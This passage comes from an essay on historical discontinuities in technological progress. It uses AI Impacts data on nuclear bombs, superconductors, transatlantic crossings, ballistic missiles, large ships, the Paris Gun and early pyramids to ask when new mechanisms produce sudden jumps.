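Explosive power per dollar, however, did not clearly jump. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about \$16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about \$111,000 if the cost of the whole project is included. In 1920, TNT cost about \$10,500 per ton, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same explosion cost \$5,600. The comparison is rough, and it favours the chemical explosives because their prices leave out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons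 were cheaper. AI Impacts notes that some theories of smooth progress predict smooth cost-effectiveness much more strongly than smooth explosive density, so the nuclear case is weaker evidence against those theories than the 7,000-year jump in explosive density suggests.

### Superconductors

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. Physicists first saw this in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1974 the highest known critical temperature had reached 23.2 K. The accepted theory, published by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer in 1957, seemed to put the limit at around 30 K.

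In 1986 researchers found a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducts at 35 K. It was the first of the cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate. YBa2Cu3O7 followed in 1987 at 93 K. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so the extra 58 K equaled about 140 years of progress. Another cuprate reached 105 K later that year, a jump of 10 years.

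The new family therefore started only about 12 K above the old record, and the big jump came a year later from a different member. Grace wondered why researchers found the least surprising cuprate first. She guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, and that such a substance becomes famous only if it is discovered before more exciting ones. Unlike the first bomb, the first cuprate did not have to be far better than its predecessors.

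AI Impacts also found a rate change, from 0.41 K a year to 5.7 K a year. Its data end in 1993, when a mercury-based cuprate reached 133 K, a record that stood for over three decades. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised it to 151 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. Pressure raises the critical temperature of this same compound, so they squeezed it between diamonds, cooled it to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. Most of the gain remained, though the new state is fragile. One sample's critical temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after they warmed the sample to room temperature.

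At normal pressure, the record superconducting temperature rose quickly for only about seven years, and the main lasting effect was a higher record. In the 33 years after 1993, it rose by 18 K, or about 0.55 K a year, which is close to the rate before the cuprates. If it had kept rising by 5.7 K a year, it would have passed 300 K by 2026.

The record temperature for superconductivity kept rising under high pressure. The mercury cuprate reached 164 K in 1994, compounds of hydrogen and sulphur reached 203 K by 2015, and a lanthanum hydride reached about 250 K in 2019. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, reported superconductivity at 298 K in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen at 260 gigapascals, about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. They measured zero resistance and saw magnetic fields lower the critical temperature, as happens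 in a superconductor. Their samples were too small to test easily for the other classic sign, the expulsion of a magnetic field.

None of these high-pressure records was a jump like the one in 1987. The step from 203 K to about 250 K, for example, equalled about 8 years of progress at the rate AI Impacts measured after 1986. It took four years, so it was about 4 years ahead of that trend. At the slower average rate since 1911, it would be about 20 years ahead. In *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026), Hanyu Liu, one of Song's co-authors, said that consumer electronics were unlikely to get a room-temperature superconductor at normal pressure within 10 to 15 years.

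The hydrogen compounds have the highest known critical temperatures, yet physicists class them as conventional superconductors, like the metals and alloys that held the record before 1986. The conventional mechanism was expected to work only up to about 30 K. These compounds make it less clear that the cuprates broke the record because they were a new kind of superconductor.

Researchers also predicted some of these records. Song and colleagues calculated that their compound should superconduct at 296 K under 250 gigapascals, and then made it. Other theorists proposed a calcium hydride in 2012, and a decade later experimenters confirmed that its critical temperature was above 200 K. Theory was a poor guide in 1985, but forty years later, calculations for a specific compound came within a few degrees of the measurement.

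### New mechanisms that brought little or no jump

Turbojet cars overtook piston cars by a small margin, then kept improving at a faster rate. The land speed record therefore shows sharp changes in its rate of improvement, but these came so close together that no car was far ahead of the average pace since the first record. Measured against short recent trends instead, several records were moderate jumps. Grace was not sure why jet cars started with such a small lead, but thought perhaps people introduce a new technology once it works at all, without waiting for it to work well.

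The laser, invented by Theodore Maiman in 1960, makes light by a different process from lamps and flames. Maiman could not get a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. His rivals were trying to build more practical designs, which were much harder to get right. Korzekwa found that the greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and every six months for over fifteen years after 1960.

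In the early 1940s, before the laser, Manhattan Project researchers used explosives to produce argon flashes brighter than the arc lamps in wartime searchlights. AI Impacts measured the argon flash of 1943 as a large discontinuity, but Grace did not judge the discontinuity robust. Comparing the laser only with ordinary lamps would overstate its advance, because the argon flash had already achieved part of it.

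Penicillin shows that a famous new treatment can leave a metric almost unchanged. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of penicillin's main early uses, and found no jump of even ten years of progress in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked about as well when patients took it, and because a cure rate can't exceed 100 percent, that left little room for a jump. The earlier drug was much more unpleasant, though, and in the decades before penicillin doctors had also used mercury and had deliberately infected patients with malaria. Penicillin may have greatly reduced the total burden of treatment, but no one has a good measure of that.

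*镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K* (朱, 2026, China Science Daily) describes nickel-based compounds as the third family of high-temperature superconductors, after the copper-based and iron-based ones. Researchers first saw the main nickel compound superconduct in 2023, at around 80 K under pressure, and had raised the family's record to 100.5 K by August 2026. By then hydrogen compounds had superconducted at far higher temperatures under pressure, so the nickel family has not held the overall record, and neither has the iron family.

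Most of these cases come from AI Impacts' collection of likely jumps, which should make new mechanisms look more disruptive than they are. A rough count by Grace also suggests this. The bomb and YBa2Cu3O7 both followed major changes in basic science, but she estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of similar importance. She added that probably far fewer of them gave people a new capability straight away, so 2 in 70 is too low an estimate of how often new mechanisms produce jumps.

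### Why first versions are usually poor

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that the first version of a major technology is almost always bad. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks. He thinks this happens because builders who want to be first give up everything except the one quality they need. A crude device is easier to build, and they learn from it how to build a better one. Later versions then improve quickly, because the first one left out many easy gains.

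Korzekwa described other patterns as well. Lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one and make its measured jump smaller, as the argon flash did for the laser. Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. He had not tested these patterns statistically, and he thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one was mostly wrong. If they hold, new mechanisms should usually produce rate changes and only occasionally jumps.

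The clearest exception he knew of was the nuclear bomb. He attributed this to the Manhattan Project's need to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. Without those constraints, he thought, its engineers would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

A critic disagreed strongly in the online discussion of his essay. Getting enough fissile material was the hardest part of the project, and physics fixes how much a bomb needs. The critic thought either fact alone made a weaker test device pointless. Governments later had to put enormous effort into making nuclear weapons *less* powerful. The critic also argued that the crude first version did exist. Little Boy, the uranium bomb of 1945, was heavy and inefficient and had hardly any moving parts, but it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

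Korzekwa replied that a less practical device would probably have been larger and heavier rather than much weaker. One plutonium design, for instance, would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. He granted the point about Little Boy, but noted that it used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was too much to spend on each of a series of rough prototypes.

This disagreement hardly matters for relative effectiveness. A 20-kiloton device would have to weigh 10,000 tons to be only twice as effective as TNT. Even an absurdly heavy test device of 1,000 tons would have been 20 times as effective as TNT, and over a thousand years ahead of the trend. The jump did not depend on Korzekwa's constraints, though they may explain why the first bomb fitted into an aeroplane.

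But the bomb does fit his pattern on cost. The first nuclear explosives cost at least as much per ton of TNT equivalent as chemical ones. Weapons in a later American plan for 3,000 would have cost about \$400 per ton, but AI Impacts calls that figure very approximate.

### Novelty or minimum performance

Minimum workable performance explains the difference between the bomb and the laser, which novelty alone cannot. In the same online discussion, Korzekwa argued that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over chemical explosives. Both rested on new mechanisms with enormous room for improvement. But a laser can work at low output, and prototypes are cheap, so Maiman could start with a dim one. A nuclear explosive that works at all will almost certainly far exceed the old record for its weight.

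The idea of a minimum explains the cuprates less well. The first cuprate barely beat the old record, so the mechanism had no high minimum, and the jump came with the next compound. One possible reason is that a compound's critical temperature is more or less built in. Engineers can run a jet engine at low power or improve it a little each year, but chemists have little room to adjust the critical temperature of a given compound, and the next compound's may be far higher. This would extend the idea of a minimum from whole mechanisms to individual materials. However, it rests on a single family, and the iron and nickel compounds show that most new compounds need not beat the record.

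The pace of the old trend also matters, regardless of the new device. When explosives were improving by 20 percent a century, a 20 percent advance was enough for a hundred-year jump. Artificial light was doubling every ten years, so a new light source would have had to be about a thousand times brighter than the last for the same jump. If explosives had been improving as fast as light, the bomb's gain of more than 2,000-fold would have equaled about 110 years of progress instead of 7,000, only just enough to count as a large discontinuity.

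A new physical mechanism is therefore a weak predictor by itself. It becomes a strong one if its minimum performance is well above the record and the record has been rising slowly. A forecaster can see how fast the record is rising but has to work out the minimum from physics, which is sometimes possible. From about 1939, most physicists came to think a nuclear weapon was plausible. Those on the Manhattan Project disagreed widely about its yield, and some expected it to fail entirely, but they had good reason to expect a huge gain if it worked. Nobody could have made a similar calculation for YBa2Cu3O7 in 1985.

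### How much weight to give new physics

The September 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others included an exchange about how far physical reasoning should override historical frequencies. Rob Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that totally new physics will one day allow bombs able to destroy cities, and asked how likely the first such bomb would be to destroy the whole Earth. Bensinger thought the history of ship and building sizes would be almost no help in answering this, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He thought even a little uncertain knowledge of the physics would be more informative than the whole history of technology.

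Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, preferred to start from how often technologies have had sudden effects. If 1 technology in 20 had a comparable sudden effect, he would start at about 5 percent and then adjust. He agreed that "entirely new physics" was an important reason to adjust, but he would still take the frequency into account, because some unknown common cause might make sudden effects rare even when the physics is new.

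Shah illustrated this with a random claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should give it a probability below 10 percent. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that probability a lot. Bensinger thought that good enough specific knowledge makes the general frequency irrelevant. For example, he said a customer in a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books.

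Holden Karnofsky, another participant, made a practical objection to Bensinger's side: many start-ups say they are about to transform an industry, and their claims also depend on physical facts that outsiders don't know. If ignorance of the physics justifies giving one dramatic claim a probability above 5 percent, he did not see how to avoid giving the same probability to many others. The underlying subject of the argument was artificial intelligence, and much of the disagreement was about whether human-level AI would involve anything comparable to new physics, which Shah doubted.

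The case histories mostly support Shah when a forecaster knows only that a new mechanism is coming. Jet cars, lasers, penicillin and nickel superconductors all had one, and none produced a clear large jump. The histories support Bensinger when somebody can calculate what the mechanism will do. Korzekwa's critic argued that a forecaster could have learned far more about the atomic bomb from precise measurements of the masses of uranium and its fission products than from the trend in chemical explosives. That is true of the energy available, but nobody knew before 1938 that uranium could split.

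Physical reasoning can also lead to confident but wrong conclusions, as it did with the 30 K limit. Extrapolated from 1985, the old trend of 0.41 K a year would have passed that limit within about two decades. Extrapolation was less misleading in this case, though neither method would have predicted 93 K by 1987.

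## Case histories: crossing a threshold

Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps set records for crossing the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the non-stop flight of 1919 and the intercontinental missile of 1957. Each technology used a different physical mechanism from the one it replaced. People had been sending telegrams overland, flying aeroplanes and firing rockets for years, but these technologies could not yet cover the distance. The four events are therefore a good test of the two-curve model, in which a new technology improves without appearing in the record until it passes a barrier.

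### The non-stop flight of 1919

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest crossing in regular service, so speed records from those years are numerous and probably fairly accurate. From 1841 to 1909 the record rose by about 0.22 knots a year, to 26.06 knots (about 30 miles per hour).

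In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, four times the speed of the ocean liners. The gain of 80 knots equalled about 361 years of progress at the old rate. Nearly ten years had passed since the last record, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* lists the flight as a jump of 351 years ahead of the trend.

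Grace compared this with what would have happened if the first aeroplane had been able to cross. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, which liners reached in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Even this overstates the Flyer's lead, because it compares a momentary top speed with a liner's average over thousands of miles. Grace thought the Flyer was probably not ahead at all if the two were measured the same way.

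Nearly the whole jump therefore built up in the sixteen years when aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. If their speed rose evenly from 26 to 106 knots, it rose by 5 knots a year, about 23 times as fast as the liners' speed. At that rate, each year before the first crossing added about 22 years to the jump.

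The related record for fastest airspeed over any distance had no entry requirement, and its history supports this explanation. The record rose fairly smoothly between 1903 and 1976. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in that period, a 19-year jump in 1956 by the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet.

The record's later rise also matched the model's prediction. It went from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945, or about 7 knots a year, more than thirty times the liners' rate of improvement.

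### Why the first ballistic missile had to be so fast

On 21 August 1957, after three failures, the Soviet Union sent an R-7 missile from Baikonur to the Kamchatka peninsula. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) calls it the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. The missile did not cross the Atlantic, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts any real system that could have carried a weapon across. Until then the fastest such system on its list was an airliner, the Lockheed Constellation, which crossed at 288 knots in 1945. That record had been rising by about 18 knots a year.

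AI Impacts thinks the R-7 averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely about 10,000. At 10,000 knots, the jump would equal around 500 years of progress at the previous rate, and at 5,000 it would still equal about 250.

The physics of a ballistic flight makes a smaller jump very unlikely. A ballistic missile burns its engines briefly and then coasts, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees needs a horizontal speed of

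$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

to travel a distance $R$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, some 350 years ahead of the aircraft trend. To keep the jump below a hundred years, the missile would have had to fly at less than 2,314 knots. AI Impacts calculated that at this speed it would have come down within 300 km.

Like the atomic bomb, the missile therefore had a minimum workable performance far above the record. Grace points out that this alone did not make a jump inevitable, because the missile might only have matched the record if aircraft had sped up sooner or rockets had arrived later. But aircraft gaining 18 knots a year would not have reached 6,900 knots until the twenty-fourth century.

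Grace argues from the same link between speed and range that a forecaster could have seen this jump coming. Once rockets were fast enough to travel between continents, the record had to jump. The German V-2 of 1944 was enough on its own to show this. It travelled about 320 km, which by the same formula implies a horizontal speed of roughly 2,400 knots, about eight times as fast as the Constellation. By the end of the war, only its range kept the V-2 out of the record.

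The missile fits the two-curve model less well after the jump, because the speed record then stayed roughly where it was. According to AI Impacts, modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the early ones probably were. The distance to the target largely fixes a ballistic missile's speed, so a faster one on the same path would overshoot.

### What experts predicted before 1957

Several people foresaw the intercontinental missile. In 1943 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, predicted a weapon that would arrive too fast to hear and could destroy Washington. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes two detailed forecasts that Arnold commissioned. In August 1945 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán reported that "a transoceanic rocket can be produced", and included a drawing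 of one with a range of 6,000 miles. In December his colleague Hugh Dryden wrote that another war would probably open with missiles fired from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away.

These forecasts are somewhat less impressive because Arnold had told the scientists to treat existing equipment only as a basis for their boldest predictions (Gorn 1994, *Prophecy Fulfilled*).

Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, disagreed. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". In a 1949 book he wrote that the V-2's range of 200 miles was close to the limit for a single-stage chemical rocket, and that rockets with a longer range would be enormously expensive and too inaccurate. Gainor notes that Bush did not mention the extra range and speed that better fuels could provide. In 1947 General Thomas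 Power predicted that subsonic bombers would do all long-range bombing for the next ten years, but the R-7 flew in 1957.

None of these forecasters expressed the jump in years of progress, but a ballistic rocket that could cross an ocean had to travel at thousands of knots. They disagreed about when one would be possible and worth its cost. The timing depended partly on progress in bombs, which a forecaster watching only rockets would have missed. The first atomic bombs weighed five tons, and a missile fired 5,000 miles might have landed 75 miles from its target. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, scientists said they could build a far more powerful warhead weighing as little as 1,500 pounds. The planned length of the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, fell from 160 feet to 75, and the Air Force gave the project high priority in March 1954.

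A forecaster also had to know which kind of missile would come first. In the late 1940s the US Air Force expected to need winged jet missiles before ballistic ones, and it cancelled its only long-range ballistic project in 1947. Von Kármán also favoured winged missiles, and one of his proposals was a pilotless aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound, perhaps after a version that flew just below it. If the first missile to cross had done so in 1957 at just below the speed of sound, it would have been only about four years ahead of the trend, compared with about 35 years at twice the speed of sound.

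The Snark, a jet-powered American winged missile, nearly reached intercontinental range before the R-7. It flew 4,400 miles on 31 October 1957, ten weeks after the R-7's success. If a winged missile had done this first, the advance would have come in steps, but the last step would still have been large. Even if one had flown that far at twice the speed of sound in 1955, the R-7 would have been about 150 years ahead of the resulting trend.

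American intelligence could only partly follow Soviet missile progress. In March 1957, five months before the R-7's success, the *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54*, a review of earlier American estimates, called firm evidence on Soviet missiles "still extremely meager". The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, written after the first intercontinental tests, describes about two firings a month since 1955 of a missile with a range of 700 nautical miles, and about a dozen tests of a version that could reach 1,100.

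### The Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866

Before 1858, a message between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. The telegraph was a new mechanism for this route because it sent an electrical signal instead of paper, but people already used it on land. The barrier was the ocean, where engineers had to lay an unbroken, insulated wire along the sea bed and detect a very weak signal at the far end.

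This barrier mattered because AI Impacts measured only the speed of messages across the Atlantic. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that this metric is narrower than message speed in general and excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances. A record that included all routes would probably not have jumped in 1858, because overland telegraphs were already in use.

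On the first cable, Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them many times. One engineer raised the voltage to try to fix this, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. The cable failed within weeks.

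Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster than the first transatlantic telegraph cable for messages longer than about 1,400 words, assuming the cable's speed for the Queen's message. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the limit would be about 3,200 words. Whether 1858 brought a jump therefore depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts somewhat arbitrarily chose 140 characters. At that length, the cable averaged about 455 knots, compared with 14 for the fastest ships, a jump of 2,085 years.

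Engineers did not get a second cable working until 1866. It carried a short message at an average of about 35,000 knots, which AI Impacts counts as another jump, equal to 1,335 years of progress at the past rate. That figure depends heavily on how one measures the past rate. AI Impacts used a straight line that included the first cable. If one measured the rate in doublings over the same years, the second cable would be only about 12 years ahead of the trend.

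Christiano's argument that builders will accept poor performance to cross a threshold sooner holds for the first cable, and doing so made the first jump smaller. The weak cable provided about one-eightieth of the speed gain, and the rest came in 1866. If the better cable had come first, the record would have jumped by more than 160,000 years of progress at the ships' rate. But telegraphy was so much faster than ships that even a barely working cable moved the record ahead by two thousand years at that rate.

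### Whether waiting attracted enough effort

If many people are waiting for a technology to cross a threshold, their money and work should make the crossing happen sooner. The new technology then has less time to pull ahead of the old one, so the jump should be smaller. People were waiting for all of these crossings, but their efforts probably affected the date of each crossing much more than the size of the jump.

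The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for a transatlantic flight. The war suspended the contest, and when peace returned several teams prepared to fly. Alcock and Brown succeeded within months. But someone would have had to cross by about 1908 to bring the jump below a hundred years, and that was only five years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. A prize was unlikely to produce an aeroplane with a range of 1,600 miles that early.

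The liners also competed hard on speed. AI Impacts thinks the shipping lines' attention to the Blue Riband may help explain why progress was so gradual in those years. But all that effort went into ships, so it could not prevent a jump when a different kind of vehicle entered the record.

Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable between 1857 and 1866, investing substantial money of his own and repeatedly raising more. The Durango Herald reports that he and his partners set up the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856 and that the British and American governments backed it. Investors lost confidence after the 1858 failure, and Field took until 1864 to raise enough capital to try again. In 1865 the new cable snapped after more than a thousand miles, and he had to form another company. The Great Eastern laid the 1866 cable, which was profitable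 at once.

Christiano's premise that larger returns attract more workers fit those years poorly. The returns turned out to be large, but after one public failure few people would pay for another attempt. Grace thinks Field may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years but hardly changed the size of either jump. Ships were gaining about 0.2 knots a year, so delaying the first cable by ten years would have raised the old record by about 2 knots, compared with the cable's 455.

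The missile attracted by far the most effort. The United States funded intercontinental missiles heavily after 1954, and the first successful Atlas flight came less than four months after the R-7's. If the Soviet programme had failed, another ballistic missile would probably have taken the record soon afterwards at about the same speed. More money could have produced a missile earlier, but a ballistic missile has to fly at about that speed to cross an ocean.

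### Crossings that brought no jump

The clearest counterexample came a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, when an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic for the first time. People had been waiting for such a flight, but the crossing took more than ten days, in several legs. The liner Mauretania had already crossed in 4.5 days in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952*.

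The aeroplane's longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the rest of the trip took long enough to cancel its speed advantage. The two flights of 1919 took place within weeks of each other and used the same kind of machine, yet only the non-stop one brought a jump. The jump depended on the speed of the whole crossing rather than on whether an aeroplane had managed one.

Radio was unlikely to have brought a jump in message speed, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), though probably for a different reason. By the time radio signals could cross the Atlantic, cables had been carrying short messages quickly for decades, so radio could improve speed very little, even though it was useful to ships at sea.

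### What a forecaster would have to track

A forecaster needs to know how well the new technology performs in settings the record doesn't cover, how fast it is improving, and how well it will perform when it first enters the record. The last is the hardest to judge, because the first version able to make the crossing may perform much worse than the best version does over short distances.

| Crossing | Old record (knots) | Past gain per year (knots) | Speed on entry (knots) | Jump (years) |
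|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 1858 | 14 | 0.21 | 455 | 2,085 |
| Cable, 1866 | 455 | about 26 | about 35,000 | 1,335 |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 26 | 0.22 | 106 | 351 |
| Ballistic missile, 1957 | 288 | about 18 | about 10,000 | about 500 |

For aeroplanes, a forecaster would have needed two curves. Extending the growth in range to 1,600 miles gives a rough date for the break, and extending the growth in speed to that date gives its rough size. The airspeed record is likely to overstate the size, because a record aircraft holds its top speed only briefly, while Alcock and Brown had to carry fuel for 16 hours. For ballistic missiles, one curve is enough because range determines speed. For cables, overland telegraphs showed how fast a message could travel in good conditions, but not how much slower it would be through 2,000 miles of undersea cable.

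Large errors in the entry level would not have changed the conclusion about any of the first crossings. If each had been half as fast, Alcock and Brown's flight would still have been about 110 years ahead of the liners, the missile about 250 years ahead of aircraft, and the 1858 cable about 1,000 years ahead of ships.

The date was much harder to predict. A war postponed the transatlantic flight, a voltage mistake and investors' loss of confidence delayed the telegraph by eight years, and the missile gained priority only after physicists found a way to make warheads lighter. In 1945, Bush and von Kármán disagreed about whether anyone would soon build a ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic, even though a forecaster could have calculated the speed of the first one to within a factor of two.

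## Case histories: neglected metrics, low investment and few builders

The other four of the ten events came from established crafts. People had long been building ships, guns, tombs and suspension bridges before they made the SS Great Eastern, the Paris Gun, the Pyramid of Djoser and the George Washington Bridge. Korzekwa excluded many records for the size of ships and structures from his study of major technological advances because he thought setting them took only someone with the means and desire to build something large.

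Some smaller naval records support his view. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found that three British warships, of 1795, 1804 and 1839, were each 25 to 41 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, though none appears to have used dramatically different technology from earlier ships. If the four large jumps also came without dramatically different technology, neglect, low spending or a shortage of builders would have to explain why nobody had made them sooner.

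### The Great Eastern

The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons by the builder's old measurement, which estimates a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width. No long record exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships, which had reached 3,853 tons by 1855. These warships seem a fair substitute, because the world's largest ship three years before the Great Eastern was only about 4 percent larger than the largest of them.

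Naval tonnage had doubled about every 163 years since 1637. The Great Eastern was about 2.6 doublings above the last record, a jump equal to 416 years of growth at that rate. Measured by displacement, the weight of water that a floating ship pushes aside, the jump was 407 years. Ships had been growing faster just before 1858, but even at the pace of 1839 to 1855, when the naval record rose from 3,104 to 3,853 tons, the Great Eastern would have been about 130 years ahead.

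A different curve removes nearly all of the jump. AI Impacts noticed that the naval data fit a hyperbola,

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. The bottom of the fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. No ship of 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of this curve, however large it was. The Great Eastern gets the full 11 years for tonnage, and 13 for displacement.

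These low figures mostly reflect how close the curve was to becoming infinite. A hyperbola of this form that passes through 3,853 tons in 1855 doesn't reach 22,990 tons until the last month before that point. Naval ships soon fell below the curve, and the largest in the series in 1876 was only 8,946 tons. So although the hyperbola describes the earlier growth of naval ships well, it gives little reason to think that a ship like the Great Eastern was due.

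The ship is less startling in length. At 211 metres, it was about 1.8 times as long and as wide as the Persia, the largest ship of 1856. Enlarging a ship by that much in every direction multiplies its volume by nearly six. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere estimates that the ship was about 40 years ahead in length, but he measured the time until somebody built a longer ship rather than extrapolating the earlier trend.

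Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to be enormous because he believed a ship that size could carry enough coal to reach India or Australia without refuelling, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern*. Shipping Wonders of the World reports that people had already known for many years that large ships suited long voyages better, and that there were few coaling stations east of the Cape of Good Hope.

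Brunel also built each of his ocean steamships larger than any before it, according to the Victorian Web, so that it could carry coal for at least the outward voyage. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives the Great Western of 1838 as 1,340 gross tons, the Great Britain of 1845 as 3,270 and the Great Eastern as 18,915. (Gross tons measure internal volume and differ from the builder's tons above.) A trend drawn through the first two ships reaches the Great Eastern's size in about 1859. Two ships make a very weak trend, but they were a better guide to the size of Brunel's next ship than two centuries of warships.

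The ship did depend on one fairly recent change, the iron hull. The Royal Navy's longest wooden warships were about 335 feet long, less than half the length of the Great Eastern, and their hulls suffered from the strain. But Brunel had already used iron for the Great Britain, so a much larger ship had probably been feasible for ten or fifteen years. HMS Warrior, one of the navy's first two iron-hulled armoured warships, gives some idea of what iron made possible without Brunel's ambition: it reached 6,039 tons in 1860, a jump of 77 years.

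Cost rose at least as fast as size. The Great Britain cost £117,000. Smithsonian Magazine puts the cost of building, launching and fitting out the Great Eastern at more than \$3.5 million, and higher estimates reach about \$6 million. At about five dollars to the pound, even the lower figure is roughly six times the cost of the Great Britain, for about six times the gross tonnage. Brunel seems to have achieved the extra size by spending more, without saving much per ton.

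The Great Eastern was a commercial failure. It bankrupted its builder, John Scott Russell, and carried 35 paying passengers on its first Atlantic crossing. Even its fullest crossing filled only a little over half of its 4,000 berths, according to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *A dream too far*. The owners never put it on the eastern route, which had too little traffic, and the Atlantic route didn't require it to carry so much coal. EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* adds that the Suez Canal made the ship's size a disadvantage, but the canal opened in 1869, when the ship was already laying cables.

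Nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, or one with a larger gross tonnage until 1901. The City of Paris, a large liner of 1889, had only a little over half its tonnage. Liners then grew quickly, and the Mauretania of 1907 measured 31,938 gross tons. Sempere thinks that competition between shipping lines prevented another jump. That may be right, but the lines also had far more passengers to pay for big ships than Brunel's backers had.

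### The Paris Gun

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with the Paris Gun. The shells rose to 42,300 metres. The previous record, held by a German naval gun of 1914, was about 17,000 metres. The altitude record for man-made objects had been rising by about 110 metres a year since the first balloons, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) counts the Paris Gun as a jump of 227 years of progress at the earlier rate.

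AI Impacts found only one earlier gun that held the record, and could easily have missed others between 1900 and 1918. But even if guns had improved evenly from 1914 to 1918, each of those years would have brought more than fifty years of progress at the old rate.

Balloonists and pilots tried to reach great heights, but the gun's builders wanted distance. Without air resistance, a shell fired at a given speed travels farthest at 45 degrees, and it rises to a quarter of the distance it covers. Fired this way at a target 75 miles away, it would climb about 30,000 metres, which would already have been more than a hundred years ahead of the altitude trend. The real shells went higher because the gunners fired at a steeper angle.

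The army gave up explosive power, barrel life and accuracy for range. According to *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris*, each 120-kilogram shell contained only 7 kilograms of explosive, the barrel needed replacing after 65 shots, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Three guns fired 351 shells between March and August, killing 256 people and wounding 620. Together, the shells carried about two and a half tonnes of explosive. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, so a weapon that did little physical damage could still seem worth building.

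Grace suggested that the jump in the altitude record might have come more from changing demand for things loosely related to altitude than from technology. Perhaps armies could have fired a shell that high for some time but had no reason to. This is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that gunmakers could have built the Paris Gun in, say, 1905.

The V-2 rocket set the next altitude record in 1942. The 1919 peace treaty had banned the Paris Gun, and the German army turned to rockets partly as a replacement. Guns did not pass 42,300 metres until someone again had a special use for one. Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude reached by a gun-fired projectile* gives the record as 180 kilometres, set in Arizona on 19 November 1966 by the High Altitude Research Project with a barrel more than 36 metres long.

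### The Pyramid of Djoser

The tallest structure on record before the pyramids was the Anu ziggurat, a 13-metre temple platform built at Uruk, in what is now Iraq, in about 4000 BC. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt in about 2650 BC, stood 62.5 metres high. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018) equates the jump to about 9,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

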